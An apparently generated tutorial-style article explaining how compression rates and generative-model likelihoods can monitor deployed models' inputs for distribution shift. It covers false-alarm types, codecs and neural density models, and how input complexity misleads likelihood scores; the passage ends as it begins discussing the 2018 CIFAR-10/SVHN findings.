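# Detecting distribution shift in the inputs of deployed models with compression rates and likelihoods, and how input complexity distorts the signal

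## What an input monitor does and what counts as a false alarm

An input monitor is a program that runs beside a deployed machine-learning model and checks whether the data reaching the model still resemble the data its developers built it on. Some monitors measure how many bits it takes to encode each input with a compressor, or with a generative model (a model that assigns a probability to every possible input), fitted to normal data. A lasting change in that number suggests that the inputs have changed. But the number also depends on how complex each input is, and much of the research on these monitors deals with this problem.

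Camera traps, the automatic cameras that ecologists leave at a fixed site to photograph passing animals, are a good example of how a deployed model's inputs change. A classifier names the species in each picture. Over a year, the foliage, weather and light change, and some species migrate away while others arrive. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) assembled picture streams from 546 cameras, each stream at least six months long, and divided them into intervals of 30 days or more. For each pair of neighbouring intervals, they added up the absolute changes in every species' share of the pictures. This sum ranges from 0 (the same mix) to 2 (no species in common). Its average over the whole stream was 0.12 for one camera and 0.77 for another.

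The classifier keeps outputting species names whether or not they are correct, so measuring its accuracy requires somebody to identify the animals in the pictures. Jeon and colleagues had labelled pictures, and they found that accuracy varied widely between cameras. They first ran BioCLIP 2, a general species recogniser, without any training on the site. It was more than 90% accurate at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% accurate at another 162. Its confidence correlated only moderately with its accuracy, and many cameras were far from the overall trend.

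In other deployments, the labels exist but arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank, which may learn that a payment was fraudulent only after an investigation or a chargeback, and that a borrower has defaulted only months after the loan. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) includes a test case in which a model predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, so its operators have to wait two weeks for complete labels. As a partial solution, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a small labelled sample to correct the bias of machine-made labels. A monitor that looks only at inputs needs no labels, but the shifts it finds may have no effect on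 performance, as the literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) points out.

### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs a model was built on and the distribution it now receives. In covariate shift, the inputs look different, but the classes and the correct label for any given input stay the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. Other causes they list are blurred cameras, heavier fog than the designers planned for, and a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. In semantic shift, the inputs contain new kinds of content, such as a species that never appeared in the training images. Label shift is a change in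 how often the known classes appear, as when species at a camera trap become more or less common with the season.

Below, "semantic shift" always means new content. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) instead defines it as a change in the relation between inputs and labels, whether or not the inputs themselves change. An input monitor can miss that kind of change completely. If the economy worsens and the same sort of loan applicants begin to default more often, the applications look the same as before and each takes the same number of bits to encode.

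Judging a single input is also different from judging a stream. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that does not come from the reference distribution, and a detector looks for it by comparing its score with a threshold. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) describes a shifted stream as a mixture in which a fraction β of the inputs comes from a new distribution and the rest from the old one. If β is 0.05, the stream has shifted even though 95% of its inputs are ordinary. A stream can also shift when every input looks normal on its own. A camera trap normally takes some pictures at night, but two weeks of only night pictures suggests a broken clock or a covered lens, which no single picture would reveal. Stream monitors therefore compare whole windows of scores or accumulate evidence from one input to the next.

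### Probability measured in bits

Suppose that the camera sends one of four messages for each picture. A code that treats them alike needs two bits per message. If the messages differ in frequency, a code with short words for the common ones does better:

| Message | Normal share | Codeword | Cost in bits | Share after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 |
| deer | 1/4 | 10 | 2 | 1/8 |
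| fox | 1/8 | 110 | 3 | 1/4 |
| badger | 1/8 | 111 | 3 | 1/2 |

No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split the stream without separators. The average codeword length under the normal shares is 1.75 bits. Each length in the table equals minus log2 of the normal share. In general, an event of probability p has an ideal code length of −log2 p bits. The logarithm is used because probabilities multiply while lengths add. If successive pictures are independent, a fox followed by an empty frame has probability 1/16 and takes 3 + 1 = 4 bits. The average of these ideal lengths is the entropy of the distribution, and no lossless code can have a shorter average length. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) sets out the rest of the theory.

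Arithmetic coding handles probabilities that aren't exact powers of one half, as most aren't, by encoding an entire sequence as one long number. It stores data x in approximately −log2 p(x) bits (*Flux as a Codec*, 2026), so an input's probability gives its code length without running the coder. Conversely, a compressor that uses L bits for an input behaves like a model that gives it probability 2^−L. Better prediction therefore means smaller files. Hurwitz and colleagues report that gzip, which searches for repeated strings, shrinks one gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, while the program that led the benchmark in September 2026 shrinks it to about 97.

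For images, the usual unit is bits per dimension, which is the code length divided by the number of values in the image. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) resizes every image to 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 3,072 values. Uncompressed, at 8 bits per value, such an image takes 24,576 bits. A model that stores it in 9,216 bits achieves 3 bits per dimension. Dividing by the number of values makes images of different sizes comparable, but it also makes large differences in code length look small. A difference of 0.1 bits per dimension is about 307 bits for the whole image, which means the model assigns one image about 2^307 times the probability of the other.

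Suppose the season changes and the messages now arrive with the shares in the last column of the table, while the camera keeps its old code. Badgers, at 3 bits each, now make up half the traffic. The average message length rises to 2.625 bits, although a code designed for the new shares would again need only 1.75. The extra 0.875 bits are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution and the old one, which is zero only when the two are identical. Because of these extra bits, a compression rate can signal a shift, and anyone monitoring the average length here would see it jump without needing any labels.

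The rate can also fall when the inputs change. If the animals leave and every picture is empty, the old code uses exactly 1 bit per picture, below the normal 1.75. A code designed for empty pictures would use almost nothing, so the old code wastes nearly 1 bit per picture, but the rate alone does not show this waste.

### How researchers score a monitor

For single inputs the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input as more foreign than a random normal one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, which does happen with likelihoods. Serrà and colleagues fitted a generative model to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and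 measured an AUROC of 0.083 against photographs of house numbers. This means that in about 92 of 100 pairs, the detector scored the house number as more normal than the CIFAR-10 photograph.

AUROC involves no threshold, but an operator has to choose one, and then the false-positive rate, the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, matters. Studies define the abbreviation FPR95 in two ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) sets the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass and reports the share of OOD inputs that also pass. Other studies set it so that the detector flags 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of normal inputs that it also flags.

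Neither measure suits a monitor that runs indefinitely. *Diffusion-Based Hypothesis Testing and Change-Point Detection* (2025) explains that almost any alarm rule will go off eventually, so the probability of a false alarm before the change point (when the distribution changes) depends mostly on how late the change comes. Researchers instead use the average run length, which is the expected number of inputs until the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed. If inputs are independent and the monitor raises an alarm at the first one it flags, a false-positive rate of 1% gives an average run length of 100. For a camera that takes 100 pictures a day, that is about one false alarm a day.

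Detection delay, the number of inputs between the change point and the alarm, measures how quickly a monitor responds. A longer run length means a longer delay, but the delay grows much more slowly than the run length. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives the classical lower bound that, for long run lengths, the worst-case average delay cannot be much shorter than the logarithm of the run length divided by the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old. In the four-message example, where the divergence is 0.875 bits, the bound is roughly 11 pictures for a run length of 1,000 and only twice that for a run length of a million. Real monitors have longer delays because the new distribution isn't known in advance.

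### Three kinds of false alarm

People use "false alarm" for three different events. A monitor may do well on one and badly on another, so we give them separate names: chance alarm, complexity alarm and harmless-shift alarm.

A chance alarm is one that goes off when nothing has changed. The false-positive rate and the average run length measure only chance alarms. The operator can make these alarms rarer by raising the threshold, but the monitor then takes longer to detect a real shift.

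A complexity alarm occurs when the complexity of the inputs changes but their content is still the kind the model was built for. For example, when snow covers the undergrowth, pictures of deer compress to fewer bits. A statistician would call the alarm a correct detection because the input distribution did change, but an ecologist who wanted to hear about unfamiliar species would call it a false alarm. Raising the threshold is a poor remedy because the change in the score is real and may be larger than the change a new species would cause.

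A harmless-shift alarm is triggered by a real change in the inputs that leaves the model working as well as before. Nguyen and colleagues want a monitor that raises no alarm in this case. An input monitor cannot guarantee that, because the size of a shift is a poor predictor of how much it harms the model's performance. According to Leest and colleagues, a failed database join that blanks out a whole group of columns may hardly affect a model, while a short delay in updating one other feature may do serious harm.

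*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests an input monitor on a model that detects runways in images from landing aircraft. The monitor checks whether each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges fall within the range seen in the training images. In the heaviest artificial fog, it rejected about 95 of every 100 images, including 67 on which the detector was right. Judged image by image, most of the rejections were unnecessary. But the fog also raised the share of images with an error from 20% to 29%, so someone watching the whole stream would have wanted to know about it.

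The blur results show that treating complexity alarms as harmless can be a mistake. Blur removes edges and fine detail, which is presumably what triggered the monitor, but the image still shows a runway, so this is close to a textbook complexity alarm. At the strongest setting, the monitor rejected every image and the detector was wrong on 62% of them, so the alarm would have been useful to a pilot.

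Published error rates are hard to compare for the same reason. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the benchmark convention of counting covariate-shifted inputs as normal, because the classifier should be able to handle them. Dario and colleagues count both covariate and semantic shift as threats, so an alarm triggered by dusk would be correct under their convention but false under the one *COOkeD* follows.

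Unnecessary alarms take time to investigate, and they can also lead to a less accurate model, because the usual response is to retrain. When Jeon and colleagues updated the recogniser at 20 of their cameras in the most straightforward way, on all the labelled pictures collected so far, its average accuracy on the following interval was 53.2%, compared with 75.8% when they left it unchanged. A more careful training recipe raised the average to 82.2%, but at some cameras it still did worse than leaving the model alone.

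## How a compression rate or likelihood score is computed

To detect shift, a program must first compute a code length, in bits, for each input. Methods for doing this differ greatly in how long they take per input, and some compute only an upper bound on the code length.

### Compressors that look for repeats

Most everyday compression programs descend from LZ77 and LZ78, two algorithms that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1977 and 1978. Both replace a repeated string with a reference to an earlier copy. LZ77 searches for the copy in a sliding window of recent data, while LZ78 builds an explicit dictionary.

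Suppose a camera trap logs E for an empty picture and D for a deer, and the log is EEEDEEDEEDE. LZ78 repeatedly cuts off the shortest phrase not already in its list, which gives E, EE, D, EED, EEDE. Each phrase is an earlier phrase plus one symbol, so the output for the last one is "phrase 4, then E". As the pattern repeats, the phrases get longer and each symbol takes fewer bits. In a log without repetition, the phrases stay short and the compression rate stays high.

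Sagan and Weissman (2024), in *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments*, turn this dictionary into a probability model. The program stores the phrases as a tree and counts which symbols have followed each partial phrase. If a partial phrase has had N continuations, of which N_a were the symbol a, and the alphabet has A symbols, the next symbol is a with probability

(N_a + γ) / (N + γA)

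The constant γ, often 1/2, keeps a symbol that has never occurred from getting probability zero. Suppose there are only two symbols, E for an empty picture and D for a deer, and E has followed a context seven times and D once. With γ = 1/2, D then has a probability of 1.5/9 in that context, so encoding a deer takes about 2.6 bits and encoding an empty picture about 0.3. Sagan and Weissman prove that the average number of bits per symbol approaches that of LZ78 as the sequence grows. The calculation handles one symbol at a time and takes time proportional to the length of the sequence, so a monitor can track the score on a live stream without writing compressed output.

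PNG filters an image to make repeats more common, then applies string matching. The encoder goes through the image row by row and replaces each value with its difference from a prediction based on neighbouring values. The *PNG (Portable Network Graphics) Specification, Version 1.2* lists five filters: None, Sub, Up, Average and Paeth. Sub subtracts the value to the left and Up subtracts the value above, so a smooth sky becomes long runs of numbers near zero. An encoder can choose a filter for each row by trying all five and keeping the output with the smallest sum of absolute values, a rule of thumb from W3C's *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)*.

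The filtered rows then go through DEFLATE, the method that gzip also uses. According to its IETF specification, DEFLATE combines LZ77 with Huffman coding, which gives common symbols short codewords. It can match repeated data at most 32 kilobytes back. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels fits entirely within that window, but each row of a photograph 1,920 pixels wide takes 5,760 bytes, so DEFLATE can find repeats only within the last five or six rows. The score is the size of the finished file in bits per dimension.

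PNG isn't fitted to any dataset, so it gives a picture the same score whether the deployed model names animals or reads X-rays. To make a compressor specific to normal data, an operator can let it process some normal data first. Hurwitz and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to append the new input x to the normal data B, compress the result, and subtract the compressed size of B alone. The difference, C(Bx) − C(B), is how much x adds to the compressed size once the compressor has processed B. Their survey applies this method to classification, where each class has its own B and x is assigned to the class with the smallest difference. A monitor needs only one B, made of normal inputs, and tracks the difference itself.

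Gzip can use only the last 32 kilobytes of B, and it has to compress B again for every new input. The newer program zstandard avoids this repetition because the operator can build a dictionary from the normal data once and reuse it. Joining files end to end does not work for images. When Hurwitz and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the bytes of one image did not help to compress another, so classification failed. Adding images together pixel by pixel worked much better, with accuracy up to 0.88. The method needed no such change for text and malware, which suggests that it suits inputs in which the same byte strings recur.

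A low score can also indicate an anomaly. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) describes a toy experiment with a chain of numbers, each equal to the previous one plus a random increment between 0 and 1, written to many digits. The experimenters replaced one increment with a one-digit number such as 0.3. The new value shared nearly all its digits with the previous one, so a Lempel-Ziv compressor needed very few extra bits for it. Picking the position with the smallest extra length identified the altered number in 100 of 100 runs. The correct probability model could not have identified it, because a uniform distribution gives every increment the same probability. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Maximum Entropy Coding* (Abolfazli, Zaeri Amirani and colleagues, 2024) develops a general test that compares −log2 p of the data under the distribution of normal data with the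 length that flexible, general-purpose codes achieve.

### An adaptive Huffman tree for audio

A Huffman code can also adapt as data arrive. *Anomaly Detection in Audio with Concept Drift using Adaptive Huffman Coding* (Kumari and Saini, 2018) uses this to detect unusual sounds in places where the background keeps changing. For example, office noise that is normal at noon is unusual at midnight.

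Their detector cuts the audio into half-second frames and describes each frame by its energy, the rate at which the waveform crosses zero, and a set of numbers summarising its spectrum. Each leaf of the coding tree represents one kind of sound and stores its average description and a weight that reflects how common it has been. For each new frame, the detector finds the leaf with the most similar description. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the leaf's weight w becomes (1 − α)w + α, where α is a small learning rate, and its average description moves towards that of the new frame. If no leaf is similar enough, the detector adds a new one at the bottom of the tree.

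The depth of a leaf is the length its codeword would have, though the program never writes any codewords. A frame's score is the depth of its leaf divided by the depth of the whole tree, so a sound that matches no leaf starts with a score of 1, the maximum. The score of a four-second event is the average over its eight frames. After scoring, the program rearranges the tree to move heavier leaves closer to the root and merges leaves whose descriptions have become nearly identical.

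Kumari and Saini tested the detector on two outdoor recordings of three hours each and on the soundtrack of the film *12 Angry Men*, which takes place almost entirely in one room. Three security guards marked the sounds that caught their attention, such as sirens, barking and a dragged chair, and a majority vote settled the labels. Two thirds of each recording served for tuning and the rest for testing. One comparison method was a Huffman tree with a fixed number of nodes, which discards its rarest sound to make room for a new one. The other was an adaptive Gaussian mixture, the usual method for this task, which keeps a few bell-shaped clusters and replaces the weakest. The numbers are AUROCs:

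| Recording | Adaptive tree with merging | Best fixed-size tree | Best Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor canteen | 0.860 | 0.798 | 0.780 |
| *12 Angry Men* | 0.836 | 0.755 | 0.814 |
| Outdoor area of an institute | 0.611 | 0.586 | 0.585 |

The comparison somewhat favours the two older methods, since their figures are the best over several sizes on the test portion itself. Still, the adaptive tree's advantage is not very secure, because raising the merging threshold on the film from 0.98 to 0.99 lowered its AUROC to 0.754, below that of the best mixture. The guards also disagreed a lot about what counted as unusual, with pairwise Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) ranging from 0.15 to 0.62. On the third recording, every method was only slightly better than chance.

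In the most informative test for monitoring, Kumari and Saini played a song in a laboratory for 98 seconds and then again, for 17 seconds, about 39 minutes later. The song's score was high at first and fell while it was still playing. At the second playing, the adaptive tree gave the song a fairly low score, while the fixed-size trees and the Gaussian mixture had discarded it and gave it a high one. An adaptive scorer like this suits the detection of brief, rare events but not of lasting distribution shift, because the tree absorbs the new distribution and the score returns to normal, possibly before anyone has looked at the alarm. Slow drift may never raise the score much. A monitor for lasting shift needs a frozen reference model, or at least a frozen copy beside the adaptive one.

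### Autoregressive models and normalizing flows

Neural generative models can capture much subtler regularities than repeated strings. An autoregressive model treats an image as a sequence of values and predicts each value from the ones before it. The code length of the image is the sum of the code lengths of its values:

−log2 p(x) = −Σ log2 p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

Developers fit the network by minimising this sum over normal images. To score a new image, the program runs the network, which outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible levels at every position. The program then looks up the probability of the level that occurs there. The individual terms of the sum also show which parts of the image the network assigned low probability.

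Generating an image with an autoregressive model is slow because the network must produce each value before it can predict the next. Scoring is faster because the whole image is already available, and common designs compute all the terms in parallel. *Compression with Flows via Local Bits-Back Coding* (Ho, Lohn and Abbeel, 2019) noted that autoregressive models had the best code lengths at the time, 2.80 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, but that decompression was extremely slow. A monitor never decompresses anything, so it gets the accuracy of these models without that delay.

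A normalizing flow is a network f that converts an image x into a list of equally many numbers, z = f(x), and can be run backwards without loss. Its developers train it so that z follows a simple distribution, usually independent bell curves, when x is normal. The score comes from the change-of-variables formula:

−log2 p(x) = −log2 p(z) − log2 |det J(x)|

The Jacobian J(x) is the table of derivatives of every output of f with respect to every input, and its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Without the second term, squeezing a wide range of inputs into a narrow range of z would make all of them look probable.

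For example, suppose the input is a single brightness value, normal values have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 8, and the flow is z = (x − 100)/8. The derivative is 1/8, so the formula's second term adds 3 bits. At x = 100, z is 0 and the bell curve contributes about 1.3 bits, for a total of 4.3. At x = 116, z is 2 and the total is 7.2 bits. If the standard deviation were 16 and the flow divided by 16 instead, the score at any given z would be 1 bit higher.

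For a 32-by-32 colour image, the Jacobian has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, more than nine million, and the time to compute a general determinant grows with the cube of the number of values in the image. Designs such as RealNVP avoid this calculation. Each layer leaves half of the values unchanged and rescales and shifts the other half by amounts that depend on the first. The determinant is then the product of the scale factors, and computing it adds almost no time to a pass through the network.

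Pixel values are whole numbers, but a flow defines a density over continuous values. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, and its negative logarithm is then below zero. The standard remedy, dequantization, adds random noise u between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. If q(u|x) is the density of the noise, the average of log2 q(u|x) − log2 p(x + u) is an upper bound on the code length of the original image. With uniform noise, the first term is zero. The score for an ordinary 8-bit image is therefore a bound, even though researchers class flows as exact-likelihood models, and it varies a little with the noise drawn.

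### Variational autoencoders and diffusion models

A variational autoencoder (VAE) explains each image through a short list of hidden variables z. It has a prior p(z), a decoder network that gives p(x|z), and an encoder network that gives q(z|x), a guess at which values of z could have produced x. The probability of x is the sum of p(x|z)p(z) over every possible z, which is far too many to compute. Developers therefore train the model on a quantity they can estimate from a sample of z, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

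ELBO = average over z from q(z|x) of [log2 p(x|z) + log2 p(z) − log2 q(z|x)]

The ELBO is never larger than log2 p(x), so its negative is an upper bound on the code length. To score a new image, the program runs the encoder, draws a z, runs the decoder and adds up the three terms. Using several draws gives a steadier score.

The last term looks odd as part of a code length, since it reduces the total. Bits-back coding, as Ho and colleagues describe it, shows where the saving comes from. Take an image for which the three terms are 9,000, 700 and 500 bits:

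1. The sender already has some other random bits to transmit. It uses 500 of them to select z, by running the decoding step of a code built for q(z|x).
2. It encodes x with p(x|z), which takes 9,000 bits.
3. It encodes z with p(z), which takes 700 bits.

The receiver recovers z and x, then works out the 500 bits that selected z. The transmission took 9,700 bits but also delivered those 500 bits of other data, so the image itself took a net 9,200 bits, or 2.99 bits per dimension. On average, this net length equals the negative ELBO.

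The negative ELBO, measured in bits, exceeds −log2 p(x) by the KL divergence between the encoder's estimate q(z|x) and the true distribution of z given x. A monitor's score can therefore rise because the image is improbable under the model or because the encoder's estimate is poor. Developers train the encoder only on normal images, so the gap may be a different size on foreign ones. This may help detection, but it also means that two images can differ in ELBO without differing in likelihood.

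Diffusion models can produce a score in two ways. During training, the developers add noise to each image in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo the steps. Treating the noisy versions as hidden variables makes the model a kind of very deep VAE, whose variational bound has one term per step. Each term measures how far the network's denoising prediction is from the best prediction possible when the original image is known. Evaluating every term takes one network pass per step, often hundreds or more. A program can instead sample a few steps and scale up the result, but this makes the score less precise.

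The other route, the probability-flow equation, replaces random noising with a deterministic path that gives the same distribution as it at each noise level. The network determines the velocity v along the path, and a numerical solver follows the image until it reaches the noise distribution, where the density is easy to compute. The log-density of the image is the log-density at the end of the path plus the accumulated divergence of v, which measures how much nearby paths spread apart. This is the continuous form of the change-of-variables formula. The method estimates the density itself, without the gap of a variational bound, but the estimate includes solver error and, for large images, random error from estimating the divergence. The solver also needs many network passes per image.

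### Lossy codecs, with a rate and a distortion

Unlike the methods above, a learned lossy codec discards some detail of the input. An encoder network turns the input into a short list of numbers and rounds them, an entropy model assigns a probability to the rounded list, and a decoder network reconstructs an approximation of the input. A new input therefore gets two scores. The rate R is the code length of the rounded list, and the distortion D is the difference between the input and its reconstruction. Developers train all the parts together by minimising R + λD on normal data, where λ sets how much weight distortion gets relative to rate.

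A foreign input can raise either the rate or the distortion, so an operator who watches only one of them can miss it. Suppose a codec fitted to forest pictures receives a picture with an unfamiliar animal. If the codec cannot represent the animal well, it may reconstruct only foliage, so the distortion rises while the rate stays normal. It may instead use many more bits to describe the animal accurately, and then only the rate rises. *Lossy Compression for Robust Unsupervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Ley and Silva, 2022) makes the related theoretical point that a codec optimised for one source uses more bits than necessary and loses accuracy when it compresses another.

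Their own detector uses the rate only in training. They applied it to the Skoltech Anomaly Benchmark, which has 34 recordings from eight sensors on a pumping system. Nearly all the recordings start normally and then contain a fault. The codec compresses and reconstructs windows of 200 time steps. The detector takes the largest scaled error among the eight sensors at each step, averages these errors over blocks of ten steps, and flags a block if its average exceeds a threshold, typically 1.

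Ley and Silva studied whether the method still works when the supposedly normal training data contain unlabelled faults. They trained on 26 recordings, with different shares of faulty data mixed in, and tested on five others. For comparison, they trained small and large versions of a plain autoencoder, which has no rate term and learns only to reconstruct its input. They measured detection with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed faults and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

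| Faulty share of training data | Lossy codec | Better of the two plain autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.827 | 0.790 |
| 1% | 0.820 | 0.801 |
| 5% | 0.835 | 0.754 |
| 10% | 0.816 | 0.775 |
| 15% | 0.777 | 0.743 |
| 20% | 0.709 | 0.685 |
| 25% | 0.632 | 0.629 |

The codec probably does better because storing a rare pattern raises the rate, so training pushes the codec to leave the pattern out, and the fault then shows up as distortion. A plain autoencoder is trained without a rate penalty and can learn to reproduce the faults. On clean data, the large autoencoder scored 0.669, compared with 0.790 for the small one.

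These figures are the highest among the configurations that Ley and Silva tried, on only five test recordings, so the smaller differences mean little. Training with a rate term did not always produce a good detector. With 5% faulty data, a smaller version of the lossy codec scored 0.642, below both plain autoencoders. No alarm depended on the rate, so the experiment supports training with a rate term but does not show how well the rate itself would detect a fault.

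Ley and Silva also tried a slower rule, in which the window moves forward one step at a time, so up to 200 windows cover each moment. The program raises an alarm for a moment if more than 85% of them flag it. They report an F1 of 0.975 for this rule, compared with 0.835 for single windows, but they show the rule on one example recording and don't say how many recordings the 0.975 covers. Because more than 170 windows have to flag a moment, the alarm comes at least 170 time steps after it.

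### Running costs, and whether to write the bits

| Scorer | Work per new input | What stays in memory | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG or gzip | One compression run | The program and a 32-kilobyte window | Size of the output |
| Adaptive Huffman tree | Comparison with every leaf, then rearrangement | Leaf descriptions and weights | Depth of the matching leaf |
| Autoregressive model or flow | Usually one network pass | Network weights | Log-probability |
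| VAE | One encoder pass, and one decoder pass per draw of z | Both networks | ELBO |
| Diffusion model | Many network passes | Network weights | Variational bound or path integral |
| Learned lossy codec | One encoder pass and one decoder pass | Both networks and the entropy model | Log-probability for the rate, reconstruction error for the distortion |

Only the off-the-shelf compressors have to produce actual compressed output, and the monitor can delete it after measuring its size. They also need the least memory, except perhaps for the Huffman tree, which had between 17 and 130 nodes on average in the three audio tests at the chosen settings. For the neural models, the weights take up most of the memory, and passes through the network take up most of the time.

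Ho and colleagues used a flow and a bits-back scheme to compare real code lengths with those implied by the model's log-probability. On CIFAR-10, the theoretical length was 3.116 bits per dimension and the real length was 3.118, a difference of about 6 bits per image. On two sets of ImageNet photographs, the differences were 0.004 and 0.002 bits per dimension. A monitor can therefore use the log-probability without coding the input and lose almost no accuracy.

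Computing the log-probability without coding the image also saves some time. On a graphics card and 16 processor cores, one CIFAR-10 image took 0.50 seconds for the network alone and 0.77 seconds with coding. In batches of 64, the times per image were 0.04 and 0.09 seconds. A version of the coder that computed the full Jacobian needed 64 seconds for a single image. The coder also needed a large stock of random bits to start from, about 40 bits per dimension for small ImageNet images, or some 15 kilobytes per image. Bits-back coding recovers these bits, so they add a negligible amount per image over a long sequence, but they add their full length when images are compressed one at a time. A monitor that only computes the log-probability doesn't need them.

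## How input complexity moves the score

A monitor for distribution shift should measure how well the reference model fits the inputs, but the inputs' code length also depends on how much detail they contain. The average code length is the sum of these two effects.

### Entropy plus divergence

Let Q be the distribution of the inputs now arriving, q(x) the probability it gives to an input x, and p the reference model. Adding and subtracting log2 q(x) gives

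−log2 p(x) = −log2 q(x) + log2 [q(x) / p(x)]

The first term on the right is the length of x under an ideal code for Q. The second is the number of extra bits that x takes because p belongs to other data. It can be negative for some inputs, but its average cannot. Averaging over inputs from Q turns the first term into the entropy of Q and the second into the KL divergence of Q from p:

mean code length = H(Q) + KL(Q‖p)

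In the four-message example, the two terms were 1.75 and 0.875 bits after the season changed, and 0 and 1 bit when every picture was empty.

The entropy H(Q) does not involve the reference model, so it contains no information about whether the inputs are foreign to that model. Only the divergence measures foreignness. People who train generative models have long known this formula, but in training the data stay the same, the entropy is a constant, and they can ignore it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, pointed out that it stops being a constant once new kinds of data arrive. If P is the distribution of normal inputs, foreign inputs from Q cost less than normal ones on average whenever

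H(P) − H(Q) > KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p)

The score wrongly ranks foreign inputs as more typical than in-distribution ones if their drop in entropy exceeds their increase in divergence from the model p. A better model doesn't necessarily help. Even if p matches P perfectly, which makes KL(P‖p) zero, a large enough drop in entropy still outweighs the foreign inputs' divergence from p.

If the foreign inputs are impossible under a perfect model, however, the divergence is infinite and no drop in entropy can hide it. Real models give foreign images finite code lengths, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor model fit may be part of the problem. The formula doesn't explain why a model fitted to animals and vehicles gives house numbers as much probability as it does, and researchers disagree about the reason. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, for instance, look for it in geometry in *A Geometric Explanation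 of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024). They also note a further puzzle, which is that these models never generate the foreign images to which they assign such high likelihoods.

The formula is exact for any model that gives a true probability to every possible input. The score of a variational autoencoder has a third term, the gap between the ELBO and the real log-likelihood. The formula does not hold as it stands for models that put all their probability on a thin surface within the space of images.

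### Three streams with invented numbers

Suppose that an operator fits a model to 32-by-32 colour pictures from a forest camera. Later, one stream consists of boats on calm water, because somebody connected the wrong camera. Another consists of the usual deer and foxes, but behind wet, windblown leaves. The figures are in bits per dimension:

| Stream | Entropy | Divergence from the model | Mean cost |
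|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Simple and foreign (boats) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Busy but familiar (deer behind leaves) | 3.8 | 0.35 | 4.15 |

An alarm that goes off when the mean code length exceeds 3.8 misses the boats. The model uses about 3,070 excess bits on each boat picture, compared with 920 on a normal one, but the boat pictures are so plain that their total code length is still about 2,460 bits shorter than a normal picture's. The same alarm goes off for the deer behind leaves because those pictures are complex, even though the classifier was trained to recognize the animals in them.

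Unusually busy pictures are rare, but their rarity adds very little to the score. If 1% of normal pictures are this busy and the stream now contains only such pictures, its divergence from the normal distribution is log2(100), or about 6.6 bits per picture, which is 0.002 bits per dimension. Nearly all of the 0.35 in the table would have to come from the model's errors on busy pictures. Most of the rise from 3.3 to 4.15 comes from entropy.

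The two effects can also cancel out. If 10% of a stream is boats, another 10% is deer behind leaves and the rest is normal, the mean code length is 3.305, almost the same as before. A second alarm for code lengths that are too short would catch a stream of only boats. But neither alarm would go off for foreign pictures with an entropy of 2.3 and a divergence of 1.0, because their mean code length would be exactly 3.3. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem raise this objection to methods that test only whether a likelihood is typical of normal data.

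So far these are averages. A detector that judges inputs one at a time could in principle still do well if the scores varied a lot. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem address this with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. Let μ be the amount by which foreign inputs are cheaper on average, and σ² the sum of the variances of the two groups' scores. A random foreign input then costs less than a random normal one with a probability of at least

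1 − σ²/μ²

For the boats, μ is 0.8. If each group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, then σ² is 0.08 and the probability is at least 87.5%, so the AUROC is at most 0.125. These bounds are loose, because with normally distributed scores the probability would be about 99.8% and the AUROC about 0.002. If the standard deviations were 0.5, the lower bound on the probability would be only 22%, which is too low to tell us much about the ranking.

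### Clothing, digits and house numbers

The problem came to wide attention in 2018. Researchers had suggested since at least 1994 that a density model could screen inputs for another model, and many assumed that the new neural generative models would do this well. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested that assumption in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and separately on CIFAR-10. They then scored held-out images from the same set and images of the same size from a foreign set. They tested the clothing model on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the CIFAR-10 model on the photographed house numbers of SVHN (Street View House Numbers). They also trained Glow on each of the two foreign sets.

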